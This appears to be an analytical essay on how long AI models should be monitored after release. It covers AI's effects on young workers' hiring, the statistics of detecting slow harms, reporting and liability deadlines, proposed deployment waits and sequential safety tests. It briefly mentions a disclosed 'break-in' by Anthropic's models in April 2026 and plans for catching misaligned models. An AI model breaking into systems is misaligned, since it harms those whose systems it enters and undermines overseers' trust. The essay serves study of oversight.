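*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

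Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap for young workers was 15% by the same measure in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it that August, 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, even though they had monthly records on millions of people.

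The gap comes from reduced hiring, since young workers in the most exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this with data on what people ask Claude. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation that an occupation's AI use leaned further towards automation. Among workers over 40, it barely differed.

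Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. When they compare only the most and least exposed groups, the gap is 18 percentage points, but it falls to 9 once they account for the share of college graduates in each occupation. It is hard to say which figure is better. Graduates may have fared poorly in recent years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

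The pandemic also complicates the timing. Exposed occupations gained 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss brought them roughly back to their 2018 and 2019 position by November 2022, and they kept falling behind for more than three years afterward. A rebound from the pandemic should have stopped at the old level, so it doesn't explain the later decline. A lasting change such as remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners, still might explain it. Lambert and Schindler studied online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data and found that the link remained.

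The most serious doubt is whether the payroll sample, which contains too many large firms, represents the country. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points (95% confidence interval, from a gap of 5.5 to an advantage of 1.1), compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed occupations did much better in the government survey. Young people may have moved to employers outside the payroll sample, so the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole economy.

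### Danish firms with and without chatbots

An occupation can be exposed to AI even if few firms in it use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) separated exposure from use in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of monthly earnings and hours. Their late-2024 survey covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They compared changes in earnings and hours between people who adopted chatbots and similar people who did not, and did the same for workplaces.

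In Denmark, the average effects of chatbots on earnings and hours were close to zero by December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, and the confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen there too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not.

This is strong evidence against the simplest account, that firms stop hiring beginners once they buy AI, but weaker evidence that AI has no effect on hiring. At workplaces that neither encouraged nor provided chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work, so the comparison group was partly exposed. The method also cannot detect an effect that is the same in both groups. If AI led every firm to hire 5% fewer beginners, the adopters because they use it and the others because they expect to use it soon, the measured difference would be zero.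 Finally, the records end in 2024, and the American gap was still widening in 2026.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found contrary evidence when they grouped US states by how much their workforces use Claude. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in those with the lightest. But these states differ in many other ways, and use of one developer's model is a rough measure of overall AI use.

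Humlum and Vestergaard found changes in the work itself that a monitor tracking only average pay and hours would have missed. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI when their employer took no initiative, and about 17% had when it did. People who adopted chatbots were also more likely to change occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to noticeably change the average.

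### Measures of the whole workforce

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the occupational mix, or how workers are divided among occupations. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, its researchers reason that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. They examined the first 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was widespread, and that exposure to AI had no visible relation to employment or unemployment. The Lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

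The Yale results conflict less with the payroll data than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The affected group is therefore under 6% of all workers, and a 19% shortfall in that group is about 1% of total employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no economy-wide job losses.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the monthly government survey behind the US unemployment rate to study recent graduates, whom many people consider the most vulnerable group. They argue that 2026 may be the first year when enough workplaces use AI for an effect to be detectable. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without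 degrees. Counting people who want a job but have stopped looking made the rate almost two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase.

A graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a café instead is employed, so unemployment figures don't show the loss. The payroll study would show one fewer job in an exposed occupation and one more in an unexposed one, so both studies can be right. The survey is also small, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis with it, the results for narrow age and occupation groups were very noisy.

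The highest estimate of missing jobs, about 1.5 million, comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and the group RAISE US. According to the summary in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs but would have about 33.4 million if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the missing jobs to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs. It names AI as one possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

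The 1.5 million job shortfall depends heavily on the assumed growth in employment. If the assumed growth rate is half a percentage point a year too high, the error accumulated since 2019 is about 1.1 million jobs, most of the shortfall. The timing is also evidence against AI as the main cause of the early losses, because white-collar employment began falling five months after ChatGPT's launch, when few businesses used AI.

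Another figure in the report is more informative because it compares industries that use AI widely with the economy as a whole. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in those industries and almost unchanged in the whole economy. But advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling.

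### The lag after electrification

Humlum and Vestergaard compare their results with the early years of computers, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) with the history of electric power. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity accelerated in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened.

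David argues that the gains came slowly because factories had to be redesigned around the motor. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. But the old factories still made money, and few owners would tear one down before it wore out.

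AI may spread much faster. It runs on computers that firms already own, and workers have taken up chatbots faster than any earlier technology, according to research that Humlum and Vestergaard cite. Firms still have to change how they organise work, train people and check results, and this is the part of David's argument that best applies to AI. But David was explaining a delayed benefit, and harm to workers can come before productivity rises, because managers can stop hiring as soon as they expect AI to do the work.

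Electrification is also a single case, and economists remember it partly because the lag was so long. It shows that a general technology can take decades to have its full effect, but it can't show how long a monitoring window must be to catch a given share of delayed effects. The 40-year lag is for electric power as a whole, and nobody could have found the effect by watching one motor manufacturer's customers.

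### How long a slow drift takes to detect

Even if an effect begins at once, monitors need time to distinguish it from ordinary fluctuations. Suppose employment in an exposed occupation drifts down by 0.1% a month compared with similar occupations, and random noise moves each month's figure by about 1% (one standard deviation), independently of other months. A monitor fits a straight line to n months of data. The standard error of its slope is approximately

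σ√(12/n³)

where σ is the monthly noise. The monitor wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no drift, and an 80% chance of detecting the drift if it is real (80% power). The drift δ must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which gives

n³ ≈ 94 × (σ/δ)²

With σ = 1% and δ = 0.1%, n is about 21 months, by which time employment has fallen by about 2%. Halving the drift lengthens the wait to about 34 months, which is less than double, because each additional month both adds a data point and extends the trend line.

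Effects take longer to detect in real data. Monitors rarely know how employment would have developed without AI, so they also have to estimate the earlier trend. They usually check many groups as well. If they test 20 occupations at the 5% level and AI affects none of them, they should still expect one false alarm, so each test has to be stricter. Finally, a bad month often carries over into the next, so each new month adds less information. The table gives approximate waits for each complication.

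| Complication | Drift of 0.1% a month | Drift of 0.05% a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | 34 months |
| 20 groups, with a 5% chance of any false alarm | 26 months | 42 months |
| Earlier trend estimated from an equally long period | 27 months | 42 months |
| Half of each month's deviation carries over to the next | 29 months | 47 months |
| All three | 47 months | 75 months |

Some shocks to employment are permanent, such as the closure of a large employer. If every monthly shock of 1% were permanent, detecting a drift of 0.1% would take about 785 months, or 65 years. Actual employment lies somewhere between this extreme and independent noise.

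The calculation also assumes that the drift starts at full strength, whereas a real drift would grow as firms adopt AI. Revisions to the data add uncertainty. The US government raised its estimates of job growth in August and September 2026 by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). Those revisions averaged 42,000 jobs a month for the whole economy, while white-collar employment has fallen by an average of about 17,000 a month since April 2023.

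Monitors can detect harm sooner by tracking the group it affects most. The 19% gap among young workers opened over 43 months, or about 0.44% a month. With the same 1% noise and no complications, it would take about 8 months to detect in that group. Spread over the whole workforce, the same effect would be a drift of about 0.025% a month and would take 53 months to detect. The advantage is smaller in practice because figures for small groups are noisier, but an average for all workers is still a poor measure for detecting harm early.

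Even after eight months, a developer would often have replaced the version it was waiting to clear.

### What monitors can track instead

Economic monitoring makes more sense for AI models as a class, with no end date tied to any one release. Within each occupation, monitors should separate age groups and count hires as well as jobs. Suppose a firm with 100 staff normally replaces 20 leavers a year and then halves its hiring. In the first month, hiring falls by 50%, but headcount falls by less than 1%. Hiring figures are noisier than headcounts, but they should show a change of that size much sooner.

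Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 21% in the western United States and 7% in the South. These regional differences become useful when monitors also know how quickly each region adopted AI and what else changed there.

Adoption is the hardest of the three to connect to jobs. Danish researchers can link a worker's survey answers to official pay records. ADP removes firms' names from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check which ones had adopted AI. Their ideal source would be frequent records of all employment that include each worker's age and occupation. Developers could also publish figures on how people in each occupation and region use their models, as Anthropic does for Claude. If only one developer does so, a firm that switches to a competitor's model will appear to have stopped using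 AI.

Monitors also need to count new kinds of work. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that standard statistics can miss jobs that emerge from new technologies. If the statistics record a lost clerical job but have no category for the job that replaced it, AI will look more harmful than it is.

Finally, monitors should fix their main measure in advance, as with a threshold for dependence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first emphasised an estimate adjusted for shocks to individual firms, which showed a 13% decline up to July 2025. They now prefer the simpler comparison, which shows a 15% decline over the same period. They explain the change openly and the difference is small, but if the effect were weaker, the choice of measure could determine whether monitors report any harm.

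## What laws and company commitments require

Legal duties fall on individual developers, so they don't cover harms that many companies' models cause together, such as a slow decline in hiring. For harm traceable to one model, the law sets many deadlines for reporting known incidents but few rules on how long a developer must keep looking for undiscovered ones.

### Deadlines for known incidents

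California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027.

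The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines. Developers have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

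These deadlines are shorter for more urgent incidents and don't depend on how long a harm takes to appear. They also start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a developer that searched its records only every five years could still meet them. Anthropic publicly disclosed its models' April 2026 break-in within a week of finding it in July, so it would have met a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery, even though nobody had looked for three months.

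*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. It adds that California must still ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Even complete reports would be a poor source for estimating delays, because they would include only grave incidents that a developer had noticed and would leave out cases like Nadia's tax bill.

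### Duties to keep looking

Of these laws, only the EU AI Act explicitly requires monitoring throughout a product's lifetime. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must collect and analyse data on how those systems perform. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone this duty from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

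A lifetime duty can cover less than a fixed period because it follows the life of the system rather than the time since each user's exposure. If a company withdraws a system after a year, some of its last users may be harmed only after the withdrawal. The FDA's 15-year monitoring period for gene therapy, by contrast, covers each patient even if the company stops making the product.

General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude have been subject to separate rules since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. Under the code of practice, developers monitor their most capable models after release, for example by collecting user feedback and giving outside evaluators access. The code sets no end date for this monitoring.

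It does require developers to review their documents on a schedule. They must assess their overall safety framework at least once a year and update the risk report on a model at least every six months while it is among their most capable, with exceptions, such as for a model that has not changed. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's version of this commitment as reassessing every six months whether its reports need updating.

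Regular reviews therefore stop once a developer's newer models have overtaken the old one, even if millions of people still use it. The developer would still have to update its risk assessment if new evidence undermined it, but someone has to find that evidence. This matters because claims of harm can arrive late, as when plaintiffs filed new lawsuits against OpenAI over GPT-4o long after the company had released more capable models.

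The American laws require less monitoring of users. SB 53 requires large developers to review their published safety frameworks every year. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could discover that a developer's monitoring doesn't work, but wouldn't study what happened to the developer's users.

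### What companies promise after release

The companies' policies are similarly open-ended. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while its older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond those duties. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes monitoring among the safeguards the company uses between training and deployment.

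Anthropic's February 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. In a 2025 plan for catching misaligned models, researchers at Anthropic proposed keeping "substantial monitoring measures in place" after rollout. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework provides for updating a model's safety case (the written argument that the model is safe enough to release) as testers find new attacks and the company revises its view of the threats.

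None of these policies specifies when monitoring ends or how long a model must go without incidents before the company would consider a given harm absent. Under an open-ended promise with no minimum period, a company could reduce its monitoring after six months and still say that monitoring continues.

### Liability for injuries that appear late

Product liability law, unusually, has a time limit written specifically for delayed harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even if nobody proves negligence. It treats software as a product, and its introductory text includes software used over the internet. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*.

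The directive sets three time limits for someone who wants to sue:

- Three years from the day the person knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable.
- An overall cut-off of 10 years from the day the product came onto the market.
- A cut-off of 25 years instead of 10, if the person could not sue in time because a personal injury was latent.

Suppose a developer releases a model in the EU on 1 March 2027 and never substantially modifies it. The ordinary cut-off for suing is 1 March 2037. If using the model causes a psychological illness that first appears in 2040, and the victim learns of the cause in June 2041, she can sue until June 2044. If she learns of it in June 2051, she has only until 1 March 2052, because the 25-year limit overrides the three-year one.

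The European Parliament's summary reserves the 25-year period for injuries whose symptoms are slow to emerge "according to medical evidence", so it probably doesn't cover a long delay in linking an injury to the model. If another user fell ill in 2030 and nobody connected the illness with the model until 2038, he would struggle to argue that latency had stopped him from suing, because the injury appeared well within 10 years. The 10-year limit could therefore matter more than the 25-year one for AI harms, which victims may not recognise for years.

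#### Which products and harms the directive covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies only to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected the wording of this date in May 2026. Models released earlier remain under the 1985 directive, which cuts off claims after 10 years, with no extension for latent injury, and does not explicitly mention software. The new directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes a model's weights as part of its business could still be liable.

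Both cut-offs restart when a product is substantially modified. Where safety rules don't define substantial modification, a change counts only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. A routine update to a chatbot might not restart the 10 years, even if it changes the model's behaviour enough to make earlier monitoring results less reliable.

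The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a diagnosed illness could qualify but a gradual loss of friends or skills would not. Nadia couldn't claim for her tax bill, and the job-seeker whom nobody hires couldn't claim either, because their financial losses don't result from any of the listed kinds of damage. Courts may also have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice is a defect in software or is information, which the directive's introductory text says is not a product.

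#### Why 10 and 25 years

The Parliament's summary justifies the cut-off only as a "reasonable length of time". The Commission's 2022 proposal allowed 15 years for latent injuries, so the final figure of 25 looks more like the result of negotiation than calculation.

The 10-year limit would probably have excluded all the daughters in the 1971 DES study, who were at least 15, but the 25-year limit would not. Even 25 years would be far too short for asbestos. In the model in which total mesothelioma cases grow with the fourth power of time since exposure, only about 15% of the cases that appear within 40 years do so in the first 25 ((25/40)⁴).

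People who start using an AI model late may have less time to sue, because the cut-off runs from when the product came onto the market. If courts count from a hosted model's original release, someone who starts using it four years later has six years left under the ordinary ten-year limit. Patients lose less time with a pill, which usually reaches them soon after the manufacturer sells it.

The right to sue also lasts longer than much of the evidence. The EU code requires developers to keep safety documentation for at least 10 years and incident records for at least five. The AI Act's minimum for the logs of high-risk systems is only six months. A court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence it has, but not a conversation that was deleted 20 years earlier. The directive partly makes up for this by letting courts presume a defect or its causal link to the damage when the victim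 shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult.

Under the directive, a developer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The relevant period includes the day of release and any later time when the product was under the developer's control. A developer that hosts a model and can update it therefore can't rely only on what scientists knew at launch. The directive does not require monitoring, but a developer that ignores later research risks liability.

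The table shows the main time limits that apply after release.

| Rule | Trigger | Start of the clock | Length | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incident report | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Report |
| RAISE Act, incident report | Critical safety incident | Developer learns of it | 72 hours | Report |
| EU code, incident report | Serious incident | Developer learns of its model's involvement | 2 to 15 days | Final report, within 60 days of resolution |
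| EU AI Act, monitoring | High-risk system on the market | Release | Lifetime of the system | No fixed date |
| EU code, monitoring | Highly capable model on the market | Release | Not specified | No fixed date |
| EU code, risk report | Model among the developer's most capable | Previous report | 6 months, repeated | Newer models overtake it |
| SB 53, framework review | Large frontier developer | Previous review | 1 year, repeated | No fixed date |
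| SB 315, audit | Large frontier developer | From 2028 | 1 year, repeated | No fixed date |
| EU code, safety records | Model on the market | Release | At least 10 years | Records may be deleted |
| EU liability, ordinary | Damage from a defective product | Release or substantial modification | 10 years | Right to compensation expires |
| EU liability, latent injury | Injury too slow for a claim within 10 years | Release or substantial modification | 25 years | Right to compensation expires |

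### Waiting periods before use

Some developers and researchers want companies to wait a fixed period before they start using a new model. This wait serves a different purpose from monitoring after release.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic, the company he runs, would experiment with a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities. During the wait, its staff will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. They can still use it for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

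The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei's view that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. This supports having some delay but doesn't explain why it should last 14 days. For legislation, Amodei proposes a delay of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could lengthen.

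Critics have mostly judged these numbers by how much they would slow AI progress. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14 days for each of six model generations would total only 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

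Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates do not cover how many problems would come to light during the wait. He calls the 14-day wait worthwhile but wants a longer one. His forecasting group had also discussed restricting companies' AI research to models trained at least nine months earlier. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&amp;D compute caps and deployment lags*, describe a variant that limits companies to models no more capable than those they had trained a set number of months before.

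*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) is closer to monitoring. It proposes banning all internal use of a new model except safety testing for 10 days, possibly rising to 90. The period would start when the developer gives an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of the model. This prevents the company from testing one version and then using another. The post argues for lengthening the wait because more capable models have problems that are harder to find in a short test, such as those that involve long tasks, memory or many copies working together. It does not base either number on data about how long such problems take to appear.

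Patel (2026), in *Anthropic &amp; OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would instead require at least 90 days of public use before a developer could use a model to build its successor. His is the only one of these waits that would also be a monitoring period after release. With millions of users, 90 days could reveal many common harms. But if a rare harm had exponentially distributed delays averaging six months, only about 39% of cases would have appeared by then, even if everyone started using the model on the first day. After 14 days the share would be 7%, and in Anthropic's version the public might not have access yet.

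| Wait | Start of the clock | Length | What must wait | Reason for the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | End of training | 14 days | Research on more capable models | A first small step, with no derivation |
| Amodei's proposed law | After training | 60 to 90 days at first | Research on more capable models | To slow self-improvement, with no derivation |
| annawang's proposal | Filing of the hash | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing | Some problems need longer tests |
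| Patel's proposal | Public release | At least 90 days | Building a successor | To learn from public use |

Outside testers often have even less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled and a person spot-checked, quotes the EU code, under which at least 20 business days are appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks (about 20 business days) before its release. It had seven days with an earlier model, GPT-4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another tester, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

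## Fixed end dates, lifetime monitoring and extension on warning signs

A developer that wants to promise more than open-ended monitoring can set an end date, keep monitoring for as long as people use the model, or monitor for a short period and extend it if warning signs appear.

A commitment to monitor until a fixed date is easy to check. If a company promises to look for account takeovers for 18 months and publish the result, anyone can see in month 19 whether it did. The end date also frees staff for the next model, and few organisations have staff to spare. Williams and Scurrell cite figures showing that fewer than half of organisations monitor the AI systems they use, and only 9% of small firms do. Among AI-based medical tools registered with the FDA, 9% have a plan for surveillance after release. For tools without one, even an arbitrary year of monitoring would be an improvement. But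 for most AI harms, nobody has enough data on how long they take to appear to justify a particular monitoring period.

Lifetime monitoring suits harms whose longest delays are unknown. The three delay curves that looked alike over twelve months had 95% windows ranging from 3 to 14 years, and monitoring for life avoids having to guess which curve is right. But a lifetime promise, like the companies' open-ended ones, sets no minimum effort. It may also end when the product does, as the EU's lifetime duty does, before the slowest harms appear.

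Extending monitoring only when warning signs appear takes little effort for harmless models and focuses effort on models with evidence of possible harm, but it fails when nobody notices the signs. Suppose a harm will produce a single case, after an exponentially distributed delay averaging 6 months, and a developer extends its 12-month monitoring period only if it detects that case. If a case that occurs during the period has a 90% chance of being detected, the chance of an extension is 78%. If it has a 10% chance, the chance of an extension is 9%. Harms that are harder to detect need longer monitoring, but under this policy they will usually get less.

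Warning signs can also come from publicity. Abraham and colleagues describe how the Guardian took an informal post about deepfake fraud from the AI Incident Database's blog and, four days later, presented it as the finding of a "study". They propose that a panel of experts, aided by statistics, judge when a type of incident has become more serious, because automatic triggers based on counts proved unreliable.

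### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Lifetime monitoring and extension both require someone to check the data repeatedly, and each check is another chance to mistake random variation for harm. If a monitor uses the usual 5% significance level once, a harmless model has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19.3%, according to lecture slides by the statistician Zhang. This is lower than the 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that ten separate data sets would give, because each check reuses the data from the previous ones. After 1,000 checks, the chance reaches 53%, according to *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter.

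The simplest way to correct for repeated checks is to use a stricter threshold at each one. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts how McPherson explained this to doctors. With ten checks, a threshold of 1.07% at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. McPherson also told researchers to fix the number and timing of checks in advance. A developer that adds an eleventh check because the tenth looked worrying raises its false-alarm rate above 5%.

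Vaccine monitors check more often than that. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US project that began near real-time monitoring in 2004, receives health records every week. It uses the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, which Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, set out and refine. Applied to an AI model, it would work as follows:

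1. Before monitoring starts, choose the false-alarm rate, the smallest number of cases that can raise an alarm, and an upper limit T. T is measured in cases expected without any extra risk, so it depends on how many people are exposed as well as on time. These choices determine a critical value. For a 5% false-alarm rate, at least four cases and T = 20, it is 3.18.
2. At each check, calculate μ, the number of cases expected so far if the model adds no risk, and count the actual cases, c.
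3. If c is larger than μ, calculate the log-likelihood ratio, LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ). This measures how much better an increased risk explains the count than the normal risk does.
4. Raise an alarm if the LLR reaches the critical value.
5. Stop without an alarm if μ reaches T first.

Suppose a developer expects one account takeover a month in a group of accounts, based on the years before it added an AI assistant. The last column of the table shows a related test, explained below.

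| Month | Expected cases, μ | Actual cases, c | LLR (alarm at 3.18) | 2ᶜ × e^(−μ) (alarm at 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.58 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 2.85 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 11 | 4.13 | 37.5 |

The maxSPRT signals in month 4. A monitor who ignored the earlier checks would have raised the alarm in month 3, because the chance of eight or more cases when three are expected is only 1.2%. The maxSPRT takes a month longer because it allows for continuous checking.

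Kulldorff and Silva recommend requiring about four cases before an alarm, because this detects problems sooner without losing statistical power. They also consider the length of monitoring less important than the speed of detection, since running an existing system for a few more months costs little, while a late alarm leaves the public exposed. Their tables support planning for a long period. With a minimum of three cases, raising the maximum length of monitoring (T) from 20 to 200 expected cases increases the chance of detecting a 50% rise in risk from 49% to nearly 100%. The average wait to detect a tripled risk grows only from 2.5 to 2.9 expected cases.

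The maxSPRT still needs a finite T, so it doesn't suit monitoring with no end date. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) instead defines a valid monitor as one whose chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit. The last column of the table is a simple example, showing how much more probable the data would be if the model had doubled the risk than if it had added none. For a harmless model, this number starts at 1 and averages 1 at every later check, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer could therefore check every day for decades, but must decide in advance which increase to look for. A test designed to find a doubling will probably miss a rise of less than 44%, because the number then tends to shrink.

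A long clean record can also delay detection of a new problem. Suppose the takeovers match expectations until μ reaches 20, and then an update doubles the risk. With T = 100, the maxSPRT would typically need about 18 more expected cases to raise an alarm, compared with about 9 if counting had started at the update. Change-point detection, which *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes for deployed models, avoids this delay by looking for a shift from the earlier pattern at any date.

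All these tests depend on the expected number of cases. If that number is 20% too low, a harmless model would rarely cause an alarm over 20 expected cases but would more often than not over 200. Monitors can look for such errors by running the same test on an outcome the model can't affect, such as takeovers of accounts that don't have the assistant. They also have to choose a risk window, as in the vaccine studies. Kulldorff and Silva assign each case to the date the patient started the drug, so with a window of W days, they know the full count for a given start date only W days later.

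When harms take years to confirm, monitors may have to use substitutes, such as complaints or changes in the model's answers. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) stresses the difference between a harmful shift and a harmless one, which shouldn't trigger a costly response. For example, a chatbot that starts giving shorter answers has changed but probably hasn't hurt anyone.

### When another period is worth its cost

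Statistical tests help monitors decide when to raise an alarm, but not whether another three months of monitoring is worth paying for. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, faced this problem with invasive weeds, whose seeds can survive unseen in the soil. They criticise declaring a weed gone at an arbitrary 1% or 5% level of doubt, and would instead stop looking when the expected costs of continuing outweigh the expected benefits.

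For an AI harm, monitoring should continue while

(chance of a first detection in the next period) × (harm avoided by detecting it) > (cost of the period)

If the harm would produce a single case, the chance of first detecting it between t and t + Δ, given that nobody has detected it yet, is

πs[F(t + Δ) − F(t)] / (1 − πsF(t))

where π is the initial probability that the model causes the harm, s is the detection probability and F is the delay distribution, as in the earlier formula for an empty record. Suppose π is 20%, s is 50%, and each quarter of monitoring costs $100,000. If detection would avoid $10 million of harm, another quarter is worthwhile as long as the chance of detection is above 1%. The table compares an exponential delay averaging 6 months with a lognormal one that has the same median, 4.2 months, but a much heavier tail (a log-standard deviation of 1.5). All of these numbers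 are invented.

| Harm avoided by detection | Stop after, exponential delay | Stop after, heavy-tailed delay |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 9 months | 9 months |
| $100 million | 24 months | 33 months |
| $1 billion | 39 months | 96 months |

The heavy tail doesn't change how long monitoring lasts for the smallest harm, because monitoring stops before the two curves diverge much. For the largest harm, it extends monitoring from just over 3 years to 8. Uncertainty about the tail therefore matters mainly for the most serious harms.

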